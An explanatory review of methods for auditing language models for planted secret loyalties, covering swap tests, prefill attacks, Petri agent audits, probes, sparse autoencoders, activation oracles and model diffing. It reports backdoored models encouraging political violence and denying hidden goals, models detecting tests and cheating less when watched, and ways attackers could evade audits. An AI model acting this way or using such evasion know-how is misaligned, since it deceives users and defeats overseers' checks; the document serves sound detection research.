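A model that merely likes a company might give it a small bonus in every comparison, while a loyal one should try harder when more is at stake for the company. *LoyalLens*, a hackathon project by a programmer who uses the name 2vane, tests for this difference. It measures how strongly a model favors the principal across a series of decisions, splits the result into a constant part and a part that grows with the stakes, and subtracts the same figures for a control model trained on nearly identical data. The models with planted loyalties showed constant favoritism but little sign of responding to the stakes. This is one small project with fictional principals, but it suggests that some of the planted models used in this research may favor their principal without working to advance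 its interests.

Better scenarios ask the model for advice or action, as in the reporter example. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, from a July 2026 hackathon, gives a small example. A model with a planted loyalty received the same business and legal scenarios with only the company's name changed. It recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for the control company, but for the target company it excused market concentration and suggested a public relations strategy. The write-up omits the number of runs and the results for an unmodified model, so it illustrates the method without showing how reliable it is.

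### Is the list of principals short enough?

An auditor running swap tests needs a list of names to try. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, or 500 to 2,000 with insiders included, which is encouraging because a computer can work through even the longer list. The amount of computation depends on how many conditions the auditor tries for each name. The table assumes 40 conditions per principal and 20 runs of each. A cell is one principal in one condition, and the fourth column adds one matched control and one reference model.

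| Principals | Cells | Conversations about the principals alone | With a control and a reference model | False alarms if the test wrongly flags 1% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 200 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 1.6 million | 6.4 million | 800 |

A large developer can easily afford the first row and probably the last. The auditor can handle the ten false alarms by repeating the flagged cells with fresh conversations. At the same 1% error rate, chance alone will rarely flag any of them again. Real but innocent differences between names will still appear, so someone has to investigate those.

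The bigger weakness is that the first round misses most small gaps. With 20 runs per arm and a 1% false-alarm rate, the test would catch a gap between 70% and 60% in a given condition only about 3% of the time. Pooling helps if the model favors the principal everywhere, because 40 conditions with 20 runs each give 800 runs per arm, more than enough to find a 10-point gap. It doesn't help if the loyalty is narrow, because a 40-point gap in only one of the 40 conditions shrinks to a single point in the pooled average, and detecting that would take more than 35,000 runs per arm. The auditor would do better to look at each condition separately, where this test would flag a 40-point gap a little more than half the time.

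This assumes that one of the 40 conditions brings out the loyalty. If the model favors the governor only when a prompt contains a certain password, an auditor could use the right name in a million conversations and find nothing. Even without a password, ten yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether the user works for a party or writes in Spanish, make 1,024 combinations. Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty would probably involve fairly specific and predictable misbehavior, which auditors could cover with realistic scenarios. That seems plausible for a model that looks for chances to help its principal, since it has to act where the principal has something to gain. It doesn't apply to a password, which the attacker can choose freely.

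The list of names is also incomplete. Banerjee drew it up with catastrophic misuse in mind, but any company that sells a product could want favorable recommendations, and there are many thousands of those. A principal could also work through a front company or a relative who isn't on any list, and a model could be loyal to whoever holds an office or knows a code word. Twenty-five names is a reasonable start, and testing them would probably reveal a broad, strong loyalty to one of them. Auditors may well be able to work through all the possible principals, but there are too many situations in which a model might favor one to test them all.

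## Questioning a model and setting AI agents to investigate it

A swap test only works if the auditor has a name to swap in. An auditor with no suspect can try to get one from the model, either by questioning it or by having another AI system talk with it until something odd turns up.

### Ways of asking

The simplest technique is to ask the model whom it secretly serves, when and how. A model with a planted loyalty may deny it because someone trained it to keep the secret. It may also be unable to describe its own behavior, since training a model to favor a politician in certain conversations doesn't necessarily teach it to report doing so.

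Other techniques exploit the fact that language models work by continuing text. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue. In a variant, the auditor starts the answer with what looks like a private scratchpad for planning the reply, in case the model conceals its loyalty only in text meant for users. Both need an interface that accepts a partly written answer, which not every developer offers.

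The auditor can also remove the chat format, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. If the whole input is "The assistant has a secret loyalty to", the model continues it like any other document and may include information it would withhold in a chat. Another option is to write an opening message and let the model write both sides of the rest of the conversation. If a particular kind of user activates the model's loyalty, the model may write that user's messages and then respond to them, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the activation condition.

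All these techniques can produce false confessions. Asked to complete the sentence "My loyalty is to", a model with no hidden loyalty may well supply a name. When Lamerton and Roger used such techniques in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an AI judge flagged 106 apparent confessions or displays of loyalty, but a manual check confirmed only 71. They could check because they had planted the loyalty themselves. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether it has a loyalty or to whom, and would have to repeat the same prompts on a reference model and look for a name that keeps coming up only in the suspected one.

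### How Petri works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates the longer kind of investigation. The auditor writes a seed instruction, a few sentences in plain language about what to look for. For the party worker's assistant, the instruction might be "Find out whether the model gives different advice about hostile reporters depending on which politician they threaten."

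In Petri, an AI model called the auditor agent then plans an approach. It can write a system prompt that sets the target model up as a campaign assistant, pose as the party worker, and invent tools, such as an email search, and the results they return. If a line of questioning fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. Afterward, a judge model scores each transcript on qualities such as deception or cooperation with misuse, so people can read the most worrying ones first.

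Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, which it acknowledged were too few to cover many unusual situations. Those seeds covered general faults such as flattery, deception and power-seeking, so someone looking for a hidden loyalty will probably have to write their own. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has over 170 seeds.

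Invented scenarios can also mislead. In some of Anthropic's tests, models tried to report their fictional employer for harmless acts such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that the models were partly following familiar story patterns. A model that protects a politician in a melodramatic scenario might also be following a story pattern, and a swap test would help show whether it is.

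### An audit of models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger tested both approaches on three versions of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each version a loyalty to the same politician. If a user seemed inclined toward violence or sabotage that would help this politician, the model encouraged it. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

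The models showed the loyal behavior in about 70% of test conversations that met the narrow activation condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician that didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those where the extremist supported somebody else.

The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At each level, they tried the five questioning techniques, which they call static because the prompts are written in advance, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. They also ran 20 Petri audits per model.

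| Level | What the auditor knows | Best static technique on any of the three models | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| 3 | Also the activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | No loyal behavior |
| 4 | Also the principal, but not the activation condition | 17% | Scores close to those of untouched models |
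| 5 | Both | 33% | Loyal behavior in 40% to 50% of audits |

Surprisingly, the activation condition didn't help at level 3. One likely reason is that asking a model about extremists is different from talking to it as one. Petri's agent could play the extremist, but it still had to guess which politician to support.

Once the auditors knew the politician's name, direct questions worked best, with 10% to 17% of responses revealing the loyalty. Neither kind of prefill revealed anything in the three models. This ranking may not be reliable, because direct questions never worked, even at level 4, in the earlier forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which used 10 responses per technique.

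The zeros are also imprecise, since zero successes in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. The scoring was strict as well, because a response counted as a confession only if it correctly identified the politician, the circumstances and the behavior. A model that named the politician but got the circumstances wrong would have scored zero, though a real auditor might have found the name very useful.

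### What full knowledge adds

At level 5, Petri's agent was told whom to support and what sort of person to play. People who read the transcripts found loyal behavior in 40% of the audits of the small model, 50% for the medium model and 40% for the large one. The small model's figure means little, because its unmodified version scored 70% and was already easy to talk into helping extremists.

To test whether the medium model favored this politician specifically, Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit with four other politicians. Three of Petri's four judge scores were clearly higher for the real principal. The static techniques also had more successes for the principal, with 9 in 50 compared with 2 to 4 in 50 for each of the others. When they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, without the activation condition, the difference disappeared. An auditor can use this check to confirm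 a suspicion that is already fairly complete, but would rarely arrive at such a suspicion by using it.

The choice of alternatives also matters, because the gap that the auditor is looking for shrinks if the model also favors closely matched controls. A fourth planted model had a less selective loyalty, and encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of test conversations, though the researchers think the true figure may be closer to 13%. Most of these conversations involved politicians similar to the principal, one of whom set off the behavior in 9 of 17 conversations.

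The most worrying result came from three more medium-sized models, whose training mixed the loyal examples with far more ordinary conversation. They showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of test conversations that met the activation condition. Yet in 20 level 5 audits of each model, Petri brought it out three times in one model and never in the other two. The agent had a correct written description of the condition, but the models had evidently learned a narrower one. An auditor could therefore guess the principal, the circumstances and the behavior correctly, run 20 audits and still clear a disloyal model.

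These results come from one scenario, small samples and models far weaker than the best of 2026. A larger model might keep the secret better, though the large Qwen model revealed it more often than the small one under direct questioning at level 5. The planted behavior was also blatant. Anyone who sees a model encourage political violence knows that something is wrong, but an auditor could read a transcript containing slightly slanted advice and not notice it. Searching the training data worked best in the study, but an outside auditor usually can't see that data.

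Other models with planted loyalties have had less thorough audits. At the *Secret Loyalties Hackathon*, a weekend event that Apart Research and Formation Research organized in July 2026, participants could try their methods on models whose loyalties they didn't know. The project that swapped company names also questioned its model directly and got only denials. In other scenarios, the model played down security flaws in fictional software and advised against disclosing them. Ordinary models sometimes give bad security advice too, so this is at most a hint that scenarios reveal more than direct questions.

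### The arithmetic of rare activation

Suppose an auditor gives up on guessing and sends the model random prompts. If a fraction p of prompts sets off the loyalty, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the activation condition at least once, where p is the fraction of prompts that meet it. If 1 prompt in 10,000 does, the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts. If the model then shows the loyal behavior only 70% of the time, as the Qwen models did, the number rises to about 43,000. If only 1 prompt in a million meets the condition, the auditor needs about 3 million prompts to have the same chance of meeting it, and still has to notice the loyal behavior when it happens.

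Good guesses greatly reduce these numbers. If a seed instruction leads to conversations that set off the loyalty one time in ten, 29 conversations are enough. This reduction is the main reason to use an investigator agent. But a clean result from a short audit proves little. By the same formula, 20 audits with no loyal behavior rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 14% in that kind of conversation.

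A developer can also look at real use, where rare conditions come up naturally. If a model has 100 million conversations a day, a condition that appears in 1 in 10,000 of them will occur about 10,000 times a day. But those conversations are hard to recognize. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would add about 100,000 false alarms a day.

### Models that recognize a test

All of this assumes that a model treats the auditor like any other user. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and current models are fairly good at it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models scored AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

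The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. A model with something to hide would have a reason to pretend it couldn't tell the difference.

Models also mention, without being asked, that they may be in a test. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported in May 2026 that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

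It is less clear how much this changes what models do. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behavior. For the newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the model's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found awareness linked to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for saying little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

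A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it suspects a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective or a false one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

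A small experiment from the same month fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat and tested the effect of adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work.

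This is a serious problem for a loyalty audit. A question about secret loyalties gives away what the audit is looking for, and so does a scenario in which one politician's name keeps appearing next to an opportunity for misconduct. Someone who plants a loyalty can also make its activation depend on the situation seeming real. In their level 3 instructions to Petri, Lamerton and Roger listed signs that the situation was real, and not a researcher's probe, among the activation conditions.

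### Making the test look real

Auditors have mostly responded by making their scenarios more convincing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor agent and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the target model receives them. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds with more specific names, places and background. Together, the two changes produced a median reduction of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested, compared with 37% for the classifier alone and 22% for the new seeds alone.

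The new, more realistic seeds place opportunities for misconduct later in the conversation, among routine material, and some models missed them. If the reporter's threat is buried in a hundred ordinary campaign emails, an assistant that never notices it will look as innocent as one that noticed it and gave honest advice. Some signs of a test can't be removed because the test depends on them. For example, the assistant must receive both sensitive documents and a perfect chance to misuse them, which few real users provide.

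Auditors can also make tests more realistic by using material from real deployments. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs audits with a model's actual system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. In related work on coding tasks, Anthropic gave the auditor agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. An AI judge comparing audits with real sessions then picked the audit as more realistic 33% of the time, up from 5%, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The rate of cheating on the tasks didn't change significantly, so the added realism hadn't exposed much hidden misconduct in these tasks.

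Most of these improvements rely on what models write, and that evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If a model stops mentioning tests, the scenarios may have become more convincing, or the model may still recognize them as tests without writing that down. An auditor who can read only the model's output cannot reliably tell which has happened.

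## Searching a model's internal activity for a favored principal

To act on a loyalty, a model must compute that its principal is involved. An auditor with white-box access can look for traces of that computation in the model's activations, even when its answers look innocent.

Suppose the auditor suspects that the party worker's AI assistant is secretly loyal to a particular governor. The auditor needs evidence that the model treats the governor's interests as a reason to act, and so tries harder when the governor has more at stake. It isn't enough to show that the model knows who the governor is, which it will have learned from news stories in its training data, even if it also speaks well of the governor.

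A model that knows about the governor, likes the governor or serves the governor will represent the governor while it writes its advice, so these cases are hard to tell apart from activations. An honest assistant that warns the worker about the governor's aggressive staff will also represent the governor. Finding that representation alongside a recommendation to threaten the reporter doesn't establish that the representation led to the recommendation.

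### Linear probes

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property off a model's activations. The auditor runs the model on texts already labeled as having the property or not, and records the activations at one layer. For each text, this gives a list of several thousand numbers, h. Training the probe means choosing a weight for each number (the list w) and an offset b so that

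p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the others. Here w·h is the sum of all the activations, each multiplied by its weight. For any new text, the probe then gives a probability at almost no cost.

A probe learns whatever best separates its labeled examples. If the auditor trains it on texts about this governor and texts about other governors, it will detect which governor a text is about, and if they train it on praise and criticism, it will detect tone. To detect loyalty directly, it would need examples of the model acting out of loyalty to the governor. An auditor who had those examples would already have evidence of the loyalty and little need for a probe.

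One way around this is to train the probe to detect something more general that might also occur in a disloyal model, such as a sign that it is doing something wrong. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on sleeper agents, models with a planted backdoor that made them write vulnerable code or insult the user when a trigger appeared. They built their probes from generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" or "no", with no information about the trigger or the behavior. The probes reached AUROCs above 0.99, apparently because the sleeper agents prominently represented whether a prompt would set off the bad behavior.

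That result may not carry over to loyalties. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the sleeper agents may have been too simple. A sleeper agent usually has one kind of trigger and one kind of response, but a loyalty can have many of both, as Lamerton and Roger point out in the forum version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. There may therefore be no single pattern to find.

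Later work shows how easily researchers can overestimate a probe. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the probe's threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. Another probe, for collusion between AI agents, ended up with an AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.60. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* (2026) warns that a probe can look reliable just because its training and test examples come from related scenarios. An auditor who trains a probe on stories about reporters should therefore test it on different material, such as contracts or court cases.

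### Catching a false denial

The auditor can also ask the assistant whether it favors the governor, and use a probe to judge whether a denial is a lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes for this on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model should have known was false. They tested the probes on eight models with planted hidden goals that the models deny having. After each denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the answer "yes" with its score for "no". The probes had to distinguish a model's denials of its own goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have.

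The researchers compared the probe with an activation oracle and a self-report. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. The self-report is the model's own probability of admitting, rather than denying, that it had been untruthful, and it can be measured without access to the model's hidden layers.

Three of the eight models resemble models with hidden loyalties. One steers business customers toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs, one promotes itself whenever users compare AI assistants, and one gives uncritical praise to people who appear to be Anthropic researchers. The table shows results for these three, the hardest model to catch, and the median. "Caught" is the share of lies flagged when the threshold allows at most 2% false positives.

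| Planted model | Oracle AUROC | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Oracle caught | Probe caught | Self-report caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% | 94% | 89% |
| Promotes itself | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 44% | 17% | 43% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 13% | 42% | 7% |
| Gets math wrong on purpose in English | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 6% | 5% | 6% |
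| Median of all eight | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 43% | 40% | 39% |

Despite the high median AUROCs, each method missed more than half of the lies in the typical model at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Access to the activations also added little to what could be learned from the model's own answer probabilities. It isn't clear that a more complicated probe would help. The probe in the table reads six layers at many positions, but a plain average of linear probes had almost the same median AUROC, 0.90.

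These results are still good enough to help an auditor decide which suspects to put through swap tests first, though they are far too weak to accuse anyone. Suppose the auditor asks the assistant about 25 possible principals and ranks its denials by the probe's score. With an AUROC of 0.91, about two of the 24 innocent names would score above the true principal on average. On a list of 2,000 names, about 180 would. These estimates assume that denials about people behave like the denials in this experiment.

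A bigger problem is that a probe may miss a loyalty that is inactive in the conversation being tested. The Bird Labs model promotes the company only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. With a free customer, it behaves like an ordinary model, and the probe flagged just 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, in those conversations, the model in some sense "believes" that it has no hidden goal. Similarly, if the governor's assistant is loyal only in conversations with party staff, probing it in a conversation about tax forms may reveal nothing.

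The probe seems to work better when the model first sees its own behavior. For the model that gets math wrong, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the researchers had the model answer a math question before asking about its goal. AUROC also rose for the other seven models. The auditor could likewise have the assistant advise a worker about the reporter, then ask whether it was protecting the governor, but the auditor would have to guess the right situation to use.

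The probes did better at monitoring agents at work. In one scenario, a user asked an agent to repay friends after a trip, but the agent had secret instructions to also send $5,000 to someone else's account. Over 14 such scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of one agent's suspicious steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. But these agents had explicit instructions to deceive the user. A model that learned to favor a governor through training may not represent what it is doing nearly as clearly.

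### Whether the model is lying at all

A lie detector can work only if the model represents the truth it is denying. Training can teach a model to recommend threats on the governor's behalf and to answer "no" when asked about its loyalty, without teaching it any connection between the two. The model would then be disloyal to its users, but its denial would not be a lie.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of planted models that researchers use in tests, and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A planted model's denials are therefore unreliable labels for scoring a lie detector. If a statement labeled as a lie isn't one, a detector that doesn't flag it is unfairly marked wrong, and a detector that does flag it may be responding to something else.

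To get better labels, researchers trained 13 models whose written reasoning mentions the hidden behavior. One of them treats its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about visiting a bakery into French, it used feminine forms, and its reasoning gave the user's sex as the explanation. But when asked directly about the user's sex, it said it didn't know.

Even with this evidence of belief, the detectors performed poorly. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on ordinary models prompted to lie, but 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. An AI judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed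 their lies.

Probes have improved quickly since then. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of these models and reported a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best probe in *Did you lie?*. They too counted a denial as a lie only if the model's reasoning revealed the goal, so an auditor who could see the reasoning could have found the goal by reading it. These tests provide little evidence about the harder case of a loyal model whose reasoning reveals nothing.

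Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be useful as one tool among many, even if it picks up general misbehavior rather than lying. The strong hope is that it could justify a statement such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability", which they consider well beyond current methods. Haralambiev (2026) argues that probes also miss models that believe their harmful behavior is right, because such models have no inner conflict to detect.

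### Sparse autoencoders

An auditor has to choose what a probe looks for, but a sparse autoencoder can turn up something the auditor hadn't considered, such as an unexpected name. It is a second network that converts the same activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths and is trained to rebuild h from that list. Training also pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any given text, so the few active features often correspond to something recognizable, such as legal threats or a particular politician. The auditor gets a list of active features, usually with short labels written by an AI model.

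The list can run to hundreds of entries, so the auditor has to rank them. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used this score:

score(f) = (average strength of f in the selected text) × ln(1/d)

Here d is the fraction of ordinary text in which feature f is active. Suppose a feature for the governor has an average strength of 2 and is active in one word in a thousand. Its score is 2 × 6.9, or about 14. A feature for formal writing with a strength of 5, active in half of all text, scores 5 × 0.7, or about 3.5, so the rarer feature ranks higher even though it is weaker.

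Cywiński and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on models that keep a secret, such as a word, an encoded instruction or the user's sex. A small AI auditor usually guessed the secret more often when it had both a conversation and the extracted features than when it had the conversation alone. A simpler method, the logit lens, translates the activations of a middle layer into the words the model seems likely to produce. It worked better than sparse autoencoders for the secret words and the encoded instructions, but worse for the user's sex.

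Neither did as well as prefill attacks, which revealed the instruction or the user's sex more than 90% of the time. Prefill attacks had revealed nothing in Lamerton and Roger's models, however. White-box tools were particularly weak on direct questions, because a model can refuse to discuss a secret without using it, and its activations may then contain no sign of the secret.

The tools' performance also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the three kinds of model without mixing in unrelated conversation. The secret affected those models' activations so strongly that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. An attacker planting a loyalty would have a strong reason to mix unrelated conversation into the training data.

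For the governor's assistant, even an accurate list of features would be ambiguous. A feature for the governor should be active whenever the worker mentions the governor, in both a loyal model and an honest one. The auditor would have to compare the assistant with a reference model. Crosscoders make this comparison more systematic by breaking down the two models' activations together.

### Activation oracles

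With an activation oracle, the auditor can ask about activations in plain language, for example "Whose interests is the assistant protecting?" The method comes from Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*. The auditor first runs the suspected model on a conversation and copies some of its activations. The oracle, a specially trained copy of the same underlying model, then receives the question together with a row of placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one copied activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

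h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the formula scales v to the length of h before adding it. The oracle then writes an answer based on the activations, without receiving the text they came from.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples of fairly simple tasks, such as answering questions about a system prompt or predicting the words just before or after an activation. None of the training activations came from models with planted secrets, yet the oracles could extract some planted secrets. On the secret-word models, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier white-box method.

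Activation oracles can invent details or give answers too vague to be wrong. An oracle may also infer the text's general topic from the activations, then answer as any reader of that text would. If the conversation concerns a threat to the governor, the oracle may name the governor only because that is the obvious guess. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce these faults in *Building Better Activation Oracles*.

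Some oracles also tend to answer "no" to every yes-or-no question. On a test for flattery, one oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" ranked the cases with an AUROC of 0.83, so an auditor should use those probabilities instead of the oracle's answer.

Repeating an open question helps filter out invented answers. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases met this threshold. Repetition can't correct a consistent mistake. If the oracle associates campaign advice with one famous politician, it may give that name all ten times. The auditor should therefore ask the same question about a reference model's activations.

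The natural language autoencoder, a newer tool that Anthropic (2026) introduced in May, doesn't need a question. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which somewhat favors informative descriptions but doesn't establish which part of a description affected the audited model's answer.

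A loyalty auditor most needs to know what caused a model's behavior. In the prompt-editing experiments of *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders all failed to improve the agent's predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior. But when an edit changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of cases.

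The researchers think the tools do better on planted secrets because the secret stands out. When a model is hiding the word "moon", a representation of the moon is suspicious in a conversation that never mentions it, whereas a model would be expected to represent the governor in a conversation about the governor.

### Steering

Steering tests for a cause by changing the activations and observing what happens to the answer. The auditor first computes a direction v, for example by averaging the activations on prompts about the governor and subtracting the average on prompts about matched controls. While the model answers a new prompt, software replaces the activation h at one layer with

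h′ = h + s × v

where a positive s strengthens the representation and a negative s weakens it. The auditor scores the resulting answers as in a swap test. If the assistant recommends threats normally but a lawyer when the governor's direction is weaker, its representation of the governor probably contributed to the threats.

Steering provides causal evidence, so Karvonen and colleagues barred it from their prediction test, where it would have come close to running the experiment itself. But it doesn't isolate loyalty, because weakening the governor's direction removes some of what the model knows about the governor along with any wish to help. An honest assistant that was reacting to the governor's reputation might therefore change its advice too. A better direction would come from pairs of prompts that both name the governor but give the governor something to lose in only one. The auditor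 would also need to repeat the test with other governors and on a reference model.

The strength s is also hard to choose. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues describe one auditing method that took about 100 trial runs to tune. A changed answer may also come from general disruption. When Cywiński and colleagues added random noise to the activations of secret-keeping models, the secrets became slightly easier to work out, mainly because the models wrote less coherently and revealed hints.

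### Separating liking from acting

LoyalLens, the hackathon project by 2vane, addresses the difference between liking and loyalty most directly. It gives a model a series of decisions and measures how strongly the model's answer probabilities favor the principal's side, y. It then fits

y = α + βm + γc

In this equation, m measures the principal's stake in the decision, and γc controls for another feature of the decision, so that the fit doesn't attribute that feature's effect to the stakes. The constant α is the lean when the principal has nothing at stake, which 2vane interprets as liking. The slope β measures how much the lean grows with the stakes, so it is a better sign than α of a reason to act.

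If the governor's assistant had an α of 2 and a β of 0, it would favor the governor equally whether the reporter's documents could lead to an awkward headline or a prison sentence. If the two values were swapped, it would be neutral about trivial matters and favor the governor more as the stakes rose. 2vane's planted models showed constant favoritism, which is an α without a clear β. Auditors would still need to compare even a clear β with a control model's, because an honest adviser also gives different advice when more is at stake.

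LoyalLens also has a probe, which distinguished a loyal model from a clean one with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. 2vane trained the two models on data that differed in only about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the answers. This close match was essential because any two separately trained models have slightly different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart for reasons unrelated to loyalty. These two differed in almost nothing but the loyalty, so 2vane could attribute the separation to it.

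An auditor of a real model has no such twin. Making one would require the original training data and knowledge of which answers the attacker had altered. An auditor who knew which answers were altered would already have found the loyalty. The probe also failed to transfer between principals, so one trained on loyalty to the governor wouldn't detect loyalty to a senator.

2vane contrasts the probe's perfect score with the 0% that black-box audits achieved in Lamerton and Roger's study when the auditors didn't know the principal, and presents access as the only difference. But those auditors had to identify an unknown loyalty without a clean model to learn from, while the probe was trained on labeled examples from both twins and only had to distinguish one twin's activations from the other's. Its score doesn't show that this method could find an unknown loyalty. The models were also very small,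 at under 2 billion parameters.

Other researchers are starting to test whether a probe trained on one loyalty can detect another. For the same hackathon, xero91 built and released ten small models for this purpose, with narrow loyalties to five kinds of principal (*Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*). If a probe trained on some of these principals could recognize loyalty to the rest, an auditor might be able to use it on the governor's assistant without having an example of loyalty to the governor.

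## Comparing a model with its earlier versions and with other models

A planted loyalty is a change that someone made to a model. An auditor with a copy from before the change can search the difference between the two versions, which is much smaller than everything the model has learned. Researchers call this model diffing. Programmers review software in a similar way, by reading the lines that changed since the last version.

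*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) points out that fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining and makes more targeted changes, so these changes should be easier to understand than the whole model. Suppose someone gave the party worker's assistant a loyalty to the governor between its March and June releases. Comparing the two versions might turn up the governor's name even if the auditor had never thought of the governor.

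### Choosing a reference model

| Reference | What the auditor needs | What else differs | When the comparison misses the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier version of the same model | Both versions' weights, or at least their output probabilities | Everything the developer changed in between | Someone planted it before the earlier version |
| A sibling trained without the suspected data or stage | The training system, and a suspicion about what to leave out | Very little | It entered at a stage that both models share |
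| Another developer's model | Access to that model | Almost everything | Both models learned it from the same source |

As in a swap test, the comparison fails if the reference model has the same loyalty. This could easily happen with a loyalty that passes from each model to its successor, because any two recent versions would both have it.

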